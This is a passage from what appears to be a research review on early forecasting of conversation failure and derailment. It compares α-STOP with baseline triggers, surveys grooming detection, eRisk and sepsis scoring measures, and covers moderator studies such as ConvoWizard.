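The researchers compared α-STOP with five alternatives. The simplest applied a tuned threshold to the same risk estimate that α-STOP uses. Two existing learned triggers also used that estimate. ALERT\* uses reinforcement learning, and FIRMBOUND extends Wald's sequential test to a limited number of observations. The fourth alternative, an end-to-end system, learned to predict and to time its alerts together, with no separate risk estimate. In the fifth, after each turn, a general-purpose language model prompted with ten worked examples estimated the chance of failure, and a threshold turned its estimates into alerts.

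The table gives each method's hypervolume, which is the area that the method's best settings cover on a plot of accuracy against how far into the run they alert. The maximum is 1.

| Method | Support | Booking | Charity | Phone apps | Household |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-STOP | **0.734** | **0.584** | **0.757** | **0.744** | **0.896** |
| Tuned threshold | 0.694 | 0.511 | 0.675 | 0.712 | 0.887 |
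| ALERT\* | 0.681 | 0.361 | 0.585 | 0.680 | 0.859 |
| FIRMBOUND | 0.669 | 0.410 | 0.609 | 0.701 | 0.869 |
| End-to-end learning | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.623 | 0.694 | 0.775 |
| Prompted language model | 0.710 | 0.505 | 0.701 | 0.719 | 0.846 |

α-STOP did best on every dataset, but the tuned threshold beat both of the earlier learned triggers and the end-to-end system on all five. Part of its lead over ALERT\* and the end-to-end system may come from the scoring. Each method's area came from its best 11 settings on the test data, and those two had only 11 to begin with, while the others had about 100. FIRMBOUND had as many settings as the threshold and still lost.

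α-STOP's own advantage over the threshold comes largely from its extra inputs. When the researchers gave it only the risk estimate, the time and α, it beat the threshold by between 0.002 and 0.033 on four datasets, less than half of the full policy's gain on each. On the booking dialogues it did much worse than the threshold, at 0.408. Learning when to stop therefore seems to help a little, and direct access to the text helps more, probably because it lets the policy correct the risk estimate.

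Some of the measured accuracy also comes from alerts raised too late to be of much use. In one charity conversation, the person being asked says at turn 18 that they will donate nothing, and the conversation continues for several more turns. An alert at turn 18 would count as a correct forecast, even though the person has already refused.

The prompted language model beat the threshold on three datasets and had the highest peak accuracy on the household tasks, at 96.6%. For each dataset, the researchers used whichever of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did best in validation. All three date from late 2025, so current models might do better.

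Speed and cost are bigger obstacles for GPT-5.2. It took three to four seconds and cost one to three cents per decision, while α-STOP took 34 to 112 milliseconds and cost at most 0.0025 cents. Monitoring a support chat of 53 messages would cost about a dollar with GPT-5.2 and 0.04 cents with α-STOP. GPT-5.2 would cost less if the provider could reuse its processing of earlier turns, which did not happen in this test.

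### Normalised time and the unknown length

One of α-STOP's inputs is "normalised time", the number of turns so far divided by a length. If that were the true length of the run, a value of 0.5 would mean that the run was half over, which no live forecaster can know. Since strong evidence tends to come late, a policy could learn to wait until, say, 70% of the run had passed, and its test results would be too optimistic.

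The current version of the paper avoids this problem by dividing the turn number by a fixed length for each dataset, the 90th percentile of run lengths. The twentieth turn therefore has the same value in a short run as in a long one, and a live system can compute that value from its turn count. An earlier version defined normalised time as *t*/*T* and elsewhere used *T* for the run's own length, so anyone reimplementing the method should check which definition their code follows.

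The scoring still uses the true length, dividing the turn of the alert by the total number of turns, but this is harmless because scoring happens after the run has ended. However, the average includes only runs with an alert, so a system could appear to alert early by alerting only in a few easy cases. The researchers checked for this and found that α-STOP's recall was comparable to that of the best alternatives.

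### Early detection of grooming

*Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) applies the same idea to a much graver problem, online grooming, in which an adult builds a relationship with a child in order to abuse them. It was the first paper to formally define early detection for this problem. Its system can raise a warning after any message, but it never declares a chat safe while more messages may come.

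Researchers used a language model to classify the latest 50 messages as grooming or not, repeating this as the chat went on. To stop one suspicious passage from triggering a warning, the system alerted only when more than five of the last ten classifications were positive. Their best version had a precision of 82% and a recall of 96%. They measured both on short excerpts, however, and said their models were not ready for real use.

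Some of that caution is due to the data. The grooming chats come from operations in which trained adults posed as children, so none involves a real victim. The normal chats are excerpts of at most 150 messages, cut wherever a conversation paused for more than 25 minutes.

An, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, argue that using a single label for each chat leads systems to judge too early, because a model trained on excerpts all labelled "grooming" learns to treat even small talk from such chats as dangerous. They therefore used an existing set of chats in which researchers had labelled individual messages by stage, and treated only messages from the later, manipulative stages as risky.

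Their model first learned to recognise risky messages, and reinforcement learning then adjusted when it alerts. An alert on a risky message brings a reward that shrinks with delay, while an alert on a harmless message brings a penalty. The model receives the full reward of 1 for staying silent through a normal chat and a penalty of 1 for missing a grooming chat. Unlike α-STOP's reward, this one does not penalise waiting in a harmless conversation.

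An and colleagues tested the systems on 69 grooming chats and 11,733 normal ones. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| System | Grooming chats with an alert | Alerts on a risky message | False alerts in normal chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogt and colleagues' best version | 69 | about 15 | about 250 |
| Message labels, no reinforcement learning | 69 | about 22 | about 40 |
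| Message labels and reinforcement learning | 68 | about 59 | about 56 |

Message labels account for nearly all of the drop in false alerts. Without them, the new model alerted in more than half of the normal chats, and reinforcement learning raised that share to over 90%. This supports the argument about jumping to conclusions and shows that rewarding good timing cannot make up for misleading labels.

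The benefit of the reinforcement learning itself is less clear. It moved most alerts onto risky messages, but it also added about 16 false alerts and missed one grooming chat. An and colleagues count an alert before the first risky message as an error, even in a grooming chat, and by that measure reinforcement learning was a large improvement. When they counted any alert in a grooming chat as correct, the model did better without reinforcement learning.

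The better measure depends on what happens after the alert. A reviewer who opens a chat and finds only small talk has no grounds to act, so an alert on a risky message is more useful. If the alert only leads to closer monitoring, an earlier one could be better. The study did not test whether a stricter threshold on the first model would have moved its alerts in the same way.

The difference in length makes all of these false-alert figures hard to trust. The normal chats in the test average 36 messages and the grooming chats 2,050. A rule that ignored the text and alerted at message 151 would raise no false alerts on this data and would catch every grooming chat that reached that length. Real friendships also produce thousands of messages, and each one is another chance for a false alert.

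### Two related systems

Like α-STOP, *ParetoMIL* (a 2025 workshop paper) learns from outcome labels alone and uses one number to control a single reinforcement-learning trigger. Its risk score can never fall during a conversation, even after an apology or a cleared-up misunderstanding. That may suit failures that nobody can undo, but it also means the score cannot be a calibrated probability, which must sometimes fall if it sometimes rises.

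*TRACER* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) forecasts failure in dialogues where a system helps someone book travel or find a restaurant. The model tracks the details the system has recorded, such as a hotel's area and price, and estimates the risk of failure from signs such as details that keep changing or required ones that are still missing. It learns only this estimate. It raises an alert when the risk crosses a fixed threshold, which the researchers chose on separate data to keep the false positive rate at or below 15%. On the test data, it caught 54% of failures with a false positive rate of 14.1%.

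The training objective includes a bonus for early warnings, but the bonus as printed probably has no effect. It counts correct predictions above 0.5, and a small change to the model usually leaves that count unchanged, so the count can't be used to work out which way to adjust the model.

The results also depend on the quality of the recorded details. The AUC was 0.741 with perfect records and 0.617 with records that a language model generated. A live system would have to use the generated records.

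### Data, transfer and lead time

A designer who already has a risk estimate needs only enough labelled conversations to set a threshold, which is a single number. A learned policy needs more, but perhaps not prohibitively many. α-STOP had its largest gain over the threshold on the charity dataset, which had only 813 training conversations, although the test set had just 102. The two standard derailment datasets are larger than the charity dataset, but there appear to be no published tests of α-STOP on either.

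Moving to a new setting is harder. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained their model on one collection of dialogues and, without retraining, tested it on two others. Its AUC was 0.771 on one and 0.494 on the other, and the second result is no better than chance. Neither a threshold nor a learned policy can compensate for a risk estimate that has stopped working. If the estimate still ranks conversations well but its values have shifted, a designer can reset a threshold with a small sample. α-STOP also relies on the text, so it may need retraining, and its developers have not yet tested it on runs from unfamiliar AI agents.

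A stopping rule can only use evidence that has already appeared. A system that waited for the first highly relevant turn would have between 16% and 41% of the run left on average, or three to eight turns in a conversation of twenty. Weaker signs appear sooner. After a quarter of a booking dialogue, the model from Nourbakhsh and colleagues had an AUC of 0.666. This rose to 0.722 at the halfway point and 0.811 at three quarters, close to the 0.819 it reached with the whole dialogue. A system can therefore raise alerts in the first half, but they will be wrong more often.

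In much longer conversations, even a cautious system can alert with plenty of time left. The reinforcement-learning system for detecting grooming waited longer than the one from Vogt and colleagues, but on average it still alerted within the first fifth of the chat, typically with hundreds of messages left.

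## Scoring alerts for correctness and for timing

Accuracy, recall and precision count an alert the same whether it comes ten messages before an attack or one, so they don't measure the notice lost by waiting. The deferral rule matched the fixed threshold's accuracy on ChangeMyView, but every alert it delayed gave moderators less notice.

### Lead time

Lead time is the number of messages or hours between the first alert and the event. If a system first alerts after message *a* and the attack is message *e*, the lead time is *e* − *a* messages. Researchers usually report the mean over *C*, the set of conversations in which the system gave a correct alert:

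$$\text{mean lead time}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}(e_i-a_i)$$

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil found that CRAFT alerted about three comments before an attack on Wikipedia and four on ChangeMyView. In clock time, over half of the Wikipedia conversations with a correct alert had at least three hours' notice, and 39% had at least twelve. On ChangeMyView, over half had at least two hours. Clock time is more useful to a moderator, because three comments might take a day on a quiet talk page and under a minute in a busy group chat.

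These figures leave out the attacks that CRAFT missed. It caught 77.1% of the attacks on Wikipedia, so only about 30% of all attacks there had a correct alert twelve hours ahead.

False alarms cause a bigger problem, because a system that alerts after the first message of every conversation has the longest possible mean lead time without having learned anything about which conversations will derail. In the 2025 benchmark from Tran and colleagues, CRAFT had the longest mean lead time of the 13 models on the enlarged ChangeMyView set, at 4.7 comments, and Gemma2 9B had the shortest, at 3.9. But CRAFT also had the highest false positive rate, 55.5% compared with 34.2% for Gemma2. Some of its extra lead time probably comes from alerting on weaker evidence, but we can't tell how much from the two averages.

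A fairer comparison sets each system's threshold so that all have the same false positive rate, which prevents a system from gaining lead time by raising more false alarms. *Cogniscope* (2026), a benchmark built from simulated users who may enter a state of cognitive risk, compares models at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

The mean also doesn't show how much lead times vary. Lead times of one and nine messages have the same mean as two lead times of five, but a moderator who needs three messages' notice could act on only one alert in the first pair and on both in the second. A tester can avoid this problem by reporting the share of all attacks with an alert at least one message ahead, at least two ahead, and so on. Missed attacks stay in the total, so skipping the hard ones doesn't improve a system's score.

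### Forecasts that change after the first alert

Lead time depends only on the first alert, but a live system can keep updating its estimate afterwards. Tran and colleagues count a recovery when a model's estimate crosses the threshold at some point but no longer exceeds it at the last forecast before the outcome. The recovery is correct if the conversation stays civil and incorrect if it derails. With *CR* correct and *IR* incorrect recoveries among *N* test conversations, their measure is

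$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{CR}{N}-\frac{IR}{N}$$

They also show that this equals the accuracy of the model's last forecast minus its ordinary accuracy, which depends on whether the model ever alerted. The table gives some of their results on the enlarged ChangeMyView set, with the last forecast's accuracy calculated from that relationship.

| Model | Correct recoveries | Incorrect recoveries | Recovery | Accuracy of last forecast |
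|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 12.0% | 7.1% | +4.9 | 67.7% |
| Gemma2 9B | 8.4% | 6.6% | +1.8 | 72.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.1% | 5.2% | +2.9 | 73.6% |
| Gemma2 9B, latest comment only | 10.0% | 14.7% | −4.7 | 64.0% |

Gemma2 and Mistral have almost the same ordinary accuracy. Mistral has a higher recovery score because it makes fewer incorrect recoveries, and Tran and colleagues suggest that it may suit interactive tools better. The evidence for this is thin, since Mistral leads by 1.1 points here but by only 0.2 on both Wikipedia and the original ChangeMyView set.

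Like mean lead time, the recovery score can favour a system that raises many false alarms, because a model can only correct false alarms it has raised. CRAFT has the best recovery score in the benchmark and the worst false positive rate. A model could alert after the first comment of every conversation and still finish with the right forecast each time. On an evenly split dataset, it would score +50, the maximum, even though it would have sent a moderator to every calm conversation.

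The measure is more useful for checking whether a model uses the earlier comments. Gemma2's accuracy barely changed when Tran and colleagues gave it only the latest comment, but its recovery score fell from +1.8 to −4.7. Without the context, a single mild comment presumably often led the model to cancel a justified warning.

Whether recovery matters depends on what happens after an alert. Some tools show participants a running estimate of the risk while they write, so both kinds of recovery affect them. If the estimate stays high after somebody apologises, it doesn't reflect their effort to calm things down, and if it falls just before an attack, it gives participants false reassurance.

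When an alert interrupts a moderator, the moderator can't recover the time spent reading the thread, even if the estimate later drops. An alert that locks the thread or sends a report to the police can't be undone either. In these cases, the tester should score the first alert as final.

Even where revision matters, the recovery score checks only the last forecast. A model that withdraws a false alarm after one comment scores the same as one that withdraws it after eight. Tran and colleagues explain that a finer measure would require labeling, at every comment, whether the conversation was on course to derail, and people would often disagree about those labels.

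### Delay counted from the first message

Some tasks have no event to count back from. In eRisk, a yearly competition at the CLEF conference on evaluating information systems, teams use social media posts to identify people who show signs of depression or another condition. A person's label has no date, so the organisers count the messages a system reads before it alerts.

Their older measure is the Early Risk Detection Error, or ERDE. Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, sets out the penalties for each person:

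$$\text{cost}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{missed case}\\ 1-\dfrac{1}{1+e^{\,k-o}} & \text{correct alert after message } k\\ 0.1296 & \text{false alert}\\ 0 & \text{correct silence}\end{cases}$$

ERDE is the average of these penalties, so a lower score is better. The penalty for delay reaches 0.5 at message *o*. eRisk has used *o* values of 5 and 50, written ERDE₅ and ERDE₅₀.

The penalty rises very suddenly. With *o* = 50, a correct alert after message 40 receives almost no penalty, while one after message 60 is penalized almost as heavily as a miss. Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, list this among the measure's faults. They also note that a perfect system still has an error above zero, because even an alert after the first message receives a small delay penalty.

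The low penalty for a false alert can give a useless system a respectable score. The 2025 test had 102 people with depression and 807 without. One team's runs flagged nearly everyone and had an ERDE₅₀ of 0.10. Another team's run found about 1% of the people with depression and scored 0.11. The scores are close because the small penalties for hundreds of false alerts add up to about as much as the penalties for missing nearly every real case.

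Since 2019, eRisk has also reported latency-weighted F1, which multiplies F1 by a speed factor. Each correct alert has a penalty that starts at zero after the first message and grows slowly:

$$\text{penalty}(k)=-1+\frac{2}{1+e^{-p(k-1)}}$$

$$F_{\text{latency}}=F_1\times\big(1-\text{median penalty over correct alerts}\big)$$

The organisers set *p* to 0.0078, based on data from 2017. With that value, the penalty does not reach 0.5 until message 142.

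This removes the sudden jump, but timing now has little effect on the score. In the 2026 results that Chiu reports, the best runs of the ten teams that completed the test had median alert times of 2 to 14 messages and speed factors between 0.95 and 1. No team's latency-weighted F1 was more than 0.04 below its plain F1. Because the speed factor uses the median, a few very late alerts also make no difference to it.

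### How eRisk scored systems in 2026

The 2026 edition had two tasks in which delay affected the score. In the early-detection task, systems received the discussion threads of 523 people one thread at a time, for up to 500 rounds. After each thread, a system either waited or raised an alert, which was final. The results include precision, recall, F1, ERDE₅₀ and latency-weighted F1.

The choice of measure can change which system scores better, as it did for two of Chiu's entries. One used a fixed threshold and alerted only after three high estimates in a row. The other replaced the threshold with a learned stopping policy that Chiu had tuned for ERDE₅₀. The learned policy scored better on ERDE₅₀ (0.07 against 0.08), but the threshold scored better on latency-weighted F1 (0.70 against 0.67). Both differences are small, and rounding may account for part of the difference in ERDE₅₀. The threshold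 might also have raised more of its alerts after message 50, where they count almost as misses under ERDE₅₀ but don't affect the median used in latency-weighted F1.

The organisers also rank people by their current risk score and check how well the ranking puts the true cases near the top. This tests forecasts that can change, such as an updated list that an expert keeps returning to. Good first alerts don't guarantee that a system's later estimates are useful. The team UET-PsyWar had an F1 of 0.78 for its alerts, but the quality of its top 100 was only 0.30 after 100 messages and 0.23 after 500, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

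In the other task, systems interviewed language models that played people with different levels of depression, then estimated each case's severity. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (Gong and Guecha, 2026) describes a score that shrinks as the interview gets longer, with the penalty reaching 0.5 at 30 messages. Gong and Guecha's best run and the winning team's both put 55% of the cases in the right severity category. After the adjustment for length, the winning team's run scored 0.39 and Gong and Guecha's scored 0.25. The winning team averaged 6 messages per interview, and Gong and Guecha's system averaged 11.5.

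### One short conversation and one long one

Suppose one conversation has an attack at message 4 and another has one at message 40. The table shows several possible alerts, with their delay penalties under ERDE and latency-weighted F1 in the last three columns.

| Attack at message | Alert after message | Lead time | ERDE₅ penalty | ERDE₅₀ penalty | Latency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
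| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 3 | 37 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 39 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

An alert after message 3 receives the same penalties in both conversations, although it gives one message of notice in the short one and 37 in the long one. In the long conversation, an alert after message 30 leaves ten messages in which to act, but it is scored as a complete failure under ERDE₅. Under ERDE₅₀, all five alerts receive the same penalty.

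The eRisk formulas also have no deadline. If a system alerted after message 5 of the short conversation, the attack would already have happened, but ERDE₅₀ would still be almost zero. Anyone using these measures for derailment has to first count such alerts as misses.

The example now adds two calm conversations and compares three systems. The Instant system alerts after the first message of each of the four conversations. The Cautious system alerts after message 3 of the short conversation and message 30 of the long one. The Selective system misses the attack in the short conversation and alerts after message 10 of the long one. Neither Cautious nor Selective raises a false alarm. The best value in each row is in bold.

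| Measure | Instant | Cautious | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | **100%** | 75% |
| Mean lead time, in messages | 21 | 5.5 | **30** |
| ERDE₅ (lower is better) | **0.07** | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| ERDE₅₀ (lower is better) | 0.06 | **0.00** | 0.25 |
| Latency-weighted F1 | 0.67 | **0.94** | 0.64 |

Each system comes first on at least one measure, so a developer could make any of the three look best by reporting only that measure. Selective has the longest mean lead time because the attack it missed is left out of its average, while Cautious caught that attack with only one message of lead time, which lowers its average. Instant has the best ERDE₅ because its two false alarms add little to its error and the Cautious system's alert after message 30 counts as a miss.

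### Accuracy against earliness

Researchers who classify time series usually measure timing as earliness, the average share of the series that has passed when the system answers. Lower values are better. Changing a system's threshold produces a curve of accuracy against earliness, so a tester can see which system is more accurate at the same earliness. The hypervolume used to evaluate α-STOP summarises such a curve as an area.

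Renault and colleagues describe another common summary, the harmonic mean of accuracy and (1 − earliness):

$$HM=\frac{2\times\text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{earliness})}{\text{accuracy}+(1-\text{earliness})}$$

On an evenly split dataset of long conversations, a system that alerts at once in every conversation has 50% accuracy and an earliness near zero, so the harmonic mean of accuracy and one minus earliness is about 0.67. A system that answered halfway through would need 100% accuracy to match that. Renault and colleagues prefer the average cost, which adds the penalties for errors and for delay that apply in the actual setting. They also recommend testing a range of penalties and comparing each method with always answering at once and always waiting until the end.

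Another drawback of earliness is that it doesn't measure how many messages remain in which to act on an alert. The Cautious system's alerts after message 3 of 4 and message 30 of 40 both come after 75% of the messages, but the first leaves one message to act in and the second leaves ten. Parapar and colleagues reject a percentage-based version of ERDE for a different reason, that nobody knows the total number of messages while a person is still posting. As with α-STOP's normalised time, the unknown total matters more for a live system's inputs than for scoring.

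### A score with a best time to alert

An alert can also come too early. The 2019 PhysioNet challenge, a public competition in medical prediction, penalised alerts that did. Systems had to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the hourly records of intensive-care patients. After each hour, a system either raised an alert or did not, and the organisers scored every decision.

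| Time of the decision | Score for an alert | Score for silence |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12 hours before sepsis begins | −0.05 | 0 |
| From 12 to 6 hours before | Rises from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| From 6 hours before to 3 hours after | Falls from 1 to 0 | Falls from 0 to −2 |
| More than 3 hours after | 0 | 0 |
| Any time, if the patient never develops sepsis | −0.05 | 0 |

The organisers added up the scores and rescaled the total so that the best possible system would get 1 and a system that never alerted would get 0. Too many false alarms could push the total below zero.

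An alert earns the highest reward six hours before sepsis begins. An alert more than twelve hours ahead receives the same penalty as a false alarm, even though the patient does develop sepsis. Between twelve and six hours before sepsis, the reward changes gradually, without the sudden jump in ERDE. The penalty for not alerting grows as sepsis approaches, so a late alert is still much better than none.

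Suppose a tester applied the alert scores to the long conversation, replacing hours with messages and counting only the first alert. An alert after message 3 would score −0.05, and one after message 30 would score 0.33. ERDE₅ ranks the two alerts in the opposite order.

A forum would need its own scoring schedule. Treatment can still help after sepsis begins, but an alert after an attack is no longer a forecast, so the reward should reach zero by then. The best lead time would depend on how quickly moderators can read a thread and respond, and Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil left that question to studies with moderators. Penalizing a very early alert makes sense if a moderator would look, find nothing wrong and stop watching, but less sense if the alert only adds the thread to a watch list.

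Scoring every decision also changes what the system should do. In the sepsis challenge, an alert that lasted one hour earned only that hour's score, so a system had to keep alerting to score well. A forum that sends a single notification should score only the first alert.

### Measures to report together

No single number measures both correctness and timing, so a tester should start with recall and the false positive rate, counting any alert after the event as a miss. The tester should also calculate precision, using the base rate at the site where the system will run.

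The most informative measure of timing is the share of all attacks that a system flags early enough for someone to act, with notice measured in both messages and hours. Testers should report this share for several amounts of notice, with every system's threshold set to give the same false positive rate. They can also report mean lead time if they state how many attacks the average leaves out. The same figures for a rule that always alerts after the first message would show how much of the notice a system could get without reading the conversation.

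If people will see the estimate change, the report should also give correct and incorrect recoveries separately. Subtracting one from the other hides whether a model is withdrawing false alarms or cancelling good warnings.

A combined score, such as an average penalty or a sepsis-style schedule, is useful when the operator can say how much a miss, a false alarm and a late alert each matter. The tester should publish these weights with the score and repeat the calculation with other weights, because changing the weight of a false alarm can change which system ranks first.

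## Choosing who receives the alert and what it does

The best time to raise an alert depends on who receives it and what it does. The same forecast can lead to a private note to the person writing the next comment, a new entry on a moderator's watch list, or a locked thread. Locking a thread by mistake does far more harm than sending a mistaken note, and a moderator needs more notice than someone who is already typing.

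### Matching the action to the evidence

In the Belgian dispute, a private note to B after the blunt "No" would have taken only a few seconds to read if the alert had been a false alarm. Locking the thread at that point would have stopped two editors from settling a legitimate question about sources.

Each action has its own benefit *B* and harm *F*, and so its own break-even risk, *F*/(*F* + *B*). The table uses made-up values.

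| Action | *B* | *F* | Break-even risk | Best action when the risk is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private note to the writer | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 20% to 58% |
| Comment from a moderator | 6 | 6 | 50% | 58% to 93% |
| Locked thread | 8 | 32 | 80% | Above 93% |

The stronger actions need more evidence than their break-even risks suggest, because they have to be better than both silence and the milder action. At a risk of 55%, a moderator's comment is worth 0.6 points, but a private note is worth 0.9.

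A note also leaves the other options open, since the system can show one after the third message and still notify a moderator after the sixth. Locking a thread ends the conversation and any chance of finding out whether it would have recovered, so there is more reason to wait before doing it.

The actions also need different amounts of notice. A note reaches the writer before they post the next comment, so it can help even when that comment would have been the attack. A moderator has to notice the alert, read the thread and reply. In a survey of 47 ChangeMyView users reported in *Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022), 25 said that moderators usually act on uncivil comments within a few hours, and 15 said it takes longer. At that speed, an alert ten minutes before an attack is no use to a moderator. A system that advises writers can therefore rely mainly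 on next-message risk, while one that alerts moderators has to forecast further ahead.

### ConvoWizard: a private warning to the writer

Chang and colleagues built ConvoWizard, a browser extension that warns people privately as they write replies on ChangeMyView. It uses CRAFT, the forecasting network from 2019.

When a user clicks "reply", the extension sends the existing comments to a server, which returns a risk score. If the score is above 0.55, the extension shows the user a box with a warning that the conversation is tense and might become uncivil. The box turns a deeper red as the score rises.

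A second box gives feedback on the user's draft reply. Every five seconds, CRAFT rescores the conversation as if the user had posted the draft. The box turns red if the draft raises the risk, and green if it lowers the risk in a thread that was already tense. ConvoWizard can score the actual draft while the user can still change it, whereas the deferral rule from Kim and colleagues has to simulate possible replies.

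The researchers avoided any wording that told users whether to post or blamed them for the tension. They gave access only to people with a history on the forum, because a troll could use the scores to make a comment more inflammatory.

In the 30-day first phase of the study, the tool was always on. Forty-seven people finished this phase and completed a survey. The second phase lasted 60 days, and 14 people finished it. When a participant first replied under a post, the tool randomly assigned that post to have feedback shown or hidden, with equal probability. It recorded the drafts either way. The researchers then matched each reply written with feedback to one the same person had written without it, in a thread with a similar starting risk, which gave them 334 pairs.

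| Measure | At-risk threads, tool off | At-risk threads, tool on | Other threads, tool off | Other threads, tool on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean drafting time | 174.2 s | 189.5 s | 124.3 s | 133.4 s |
| Correlation between time spent and the draft's risk | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Comments classed as formal | 81.8% | 87.1% | 92.8% | 92.1% |
| Sentences that were questions | 15.3% | 20.4% | 11.6% | 14.3% |

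In at-risk threads, people spent about 9% more time on their replies when they saw the warning, although the replies were not significantly longer. The risk score tended to fall as they wrote with the tool, whereas it tended to rise without it. They also asked more questions and wrote more formally with the tool.

Chang and colleagues attribute the extra time to the warnings, because the difference was statistically significant only in at-risk threads. But drafting time also rose by 7% in the other threads, where the first box showed no warning, so some of the delay may come from having any feedback on the screen.

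The correlations are tiny, and the evidence for them is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. A correlation of 0.05 reaches the reported level only with more than 2,600 data points, so the test must have counted many snapshots of the same draft as separate observations. In threads that were not at risk, the pattern was reversed, with scores falling less when the tool was on.

A more serious problem is that CRAFT both gave the warnings and scored the drafts. One participant learned to avoid words such as "you" that seemed to trigger the tool, "whether or not I was being confrontational". Such edits lower the score without necessarily making a comment kinder. Having independent readers compare the replies, or checking how often an attack followed, would be a stronger test. The study did neither, so it shows that warnings can change how people write, but not that they prevent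 derailment.

The participants had volunteered for a study of civility and were probably more thoughtful about it than most users. Those in the second phase had already used the tool for a month. If they had picked up calmer habits, their replies without the tool would have been calmer too, and the comparison would understate the tool's effect.

### What the participants thought

In the survey, 77.1% found ConvoWizard's feedback on their drafts at least somewhat useful. That percentage corresponds to 27 of 35 people, and the 35 were probably those who remembered seeing the feedback change. Just over half said it had kept them out of a fight. Participants were less impressed by the warning about the existing thread. Of the 47 participants, 22 thought the tool was worse than they were at judging whether a discussion was getting tense, and 9 thought it was better.

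Even an imperfect warning could be useful. One participant, who didn't always read all the earlier comments, went back and read them when the tool gave a warning. If the warning is wrong, the user has only read some extra comments.

A private warning can still have unwanted effects. Of the 38 people who remembered seeing a warning about a thread, 20 said it had affected whether they replied. If warnings mostly drive away considerate people, those who remain in tense threads will be more willing to fight. Chang and colleagues also worry that such tools could discourage legitimate disagreement or police the tone of people who already struggle to be heard.

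### How false alarms wear away trust

In the survey, 61.7% of participants called false alarms a common issue, compared with 34.1% for missed tension. This fits CRAFT's high false positive rate on ChangeMyView.

One participant wrote that the tool "seemed to say everything was in danger of tension". Another stopped paying much attention to the draft feedback because it kept switching back and forth, and suspected they had ignored some good advice as a result.

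A false alarm therefore wastes the time it takes to read and also makes people less likely to act on the next alert. If users start ignoring half the private notes they would once have followed, the break-even risk for a note rises from 20% to 33%. A system that keeps its old threshold will then show many notes that aren't worth showing, which will probably reduce trust further.

Designers can slow this decline by limiting how often each person sees a warning, or by changing the display only after a lasting change in the score. Chang and colleagues suggest letting users choose how sensitive the tool should be. Almost half of the participants also wanted more transparency. A warning that points to a particular phrase is easier to check, and users may be more forgiving of a wrong warning if they can see why it is wrong.

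### What Wikipedia's moderators want

Moderators already do some forecasting. For *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022), Schluger, Chang and colleagues interviewed nine Wikipedia administrators who moderate talk pages. All nine thought they could sometimes tell that a conversation would turn uncivil. Four were confident they could do this anywhere on Wikipedia, while four thought they could do it only in particular settings, and with low confidence. The ninth thought they could do it only on a few topics, among people they knew.

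Five of the nine administrators relied on what people had written and its tone. One administrator gave the example of an editor who opens a discussion by tersely demanding to know why someone undid their edit. The other four used only background information, such as the topic, the number of participants and how experienced they were.

When moderators were unsure, they often preferred to keep watching, but they found this hard. One left discussions that seemed likely to go wrong open in browser tabs, because Wikipedia had no easy way to follow a single discussion. Another tended to move on and miss the conflict when it broke out. There were also far too many conversations to check by hand.

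When moderators did step in early, they might join the discussion as an ordinary participant and steer it back to the topic, post a single neutral comment that addressed both sides, or remind everyone of the rules. A reminder takes the least effort, since it requires little knowledge of the dispute.

These friendly interventions can backfire. One administrator had mostly given them up, because editors assume that an administrator who appears in a dispute is preparing to punish someone. Instead, the administrator sometimes wrote privately to a participant they knew. A moderator may therefore need stronger evidence before commenting publicly than the comment's mild wording suggests.

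Schluger and colleagues showed the administrators a prototype that ranked live conversations by their CRAFT scores, with arrows showing recent changes in the scores. It covered eight talk pages where they expected conflict, including those for Donald Trump and global warming. Five of the nine administrators said that both the score and the arrow would help them find risky conversations.

Three also wanted to see a conversation's age, because one that has been silent for days is probably over. Another three wanted a summary of its latest part, since arguments often drift from their original topic. One administrator thought the score for a tense thread was too high because the angry editor would probably just leave. The model had not allowed enough for the chance that the conversation would end before it got worse. Moderators would still want to know about such a thread, though, because Wikipedia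 struggles to keep its editors.

Unlike separate alerts, a ranked list needs no fixed threshold, since moderators can start at the top and stop when they run out of time. A conversation that recovers moves down the list, so nobody has to cancel an alert. But a list helps only when somebody looks at it, and a moderator who checks it once a day will miss a thread that derails in an hour.

### Acting on a forecast without punishing anyone

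Wikipedia's rules allow sanctions, such as blocking an editor, only after an actual offence. A forecast can therefore lead to a reminder or a comment, but not a sanction. One administrator said they would trust a tool that highlighted a heated discussion, but would be less inclined to trust one that told them to block somebody.

The moderators disagreed about whether the forecast should include personal information. Five asked for details about participants, such as their usernames or how long they had been on the site. The administrator who distrusted automated blocking also suggested showing how each person's comments usually score, but admitted that this was "Big Brother territory".

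Schluger and colleagues argue against such profiles. The model's mistakes may fall more heavily on marginalised groups, and a running record would give people bad reputations based on those mistakes. They might then attract more scrutiny, even in a calm conversation.

A high score also doesn't show who is responsible for the tension. Moderators described editors who push their own views relentlessly while staying within the rules, until somebody else loses their temper. A tool that named the person most likely to write the attack might single out the person being provoked. It is safer for an alert to identify the conversation and let moderators work out what happened.

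The researchers recruited nine people through participants' referrals, and each tried the prototype during an interview of about an hour. These findings are good evidence of what some moderators want, but not of whether the tool would prevent attacks.

### Nextdoor's reminder before the first word

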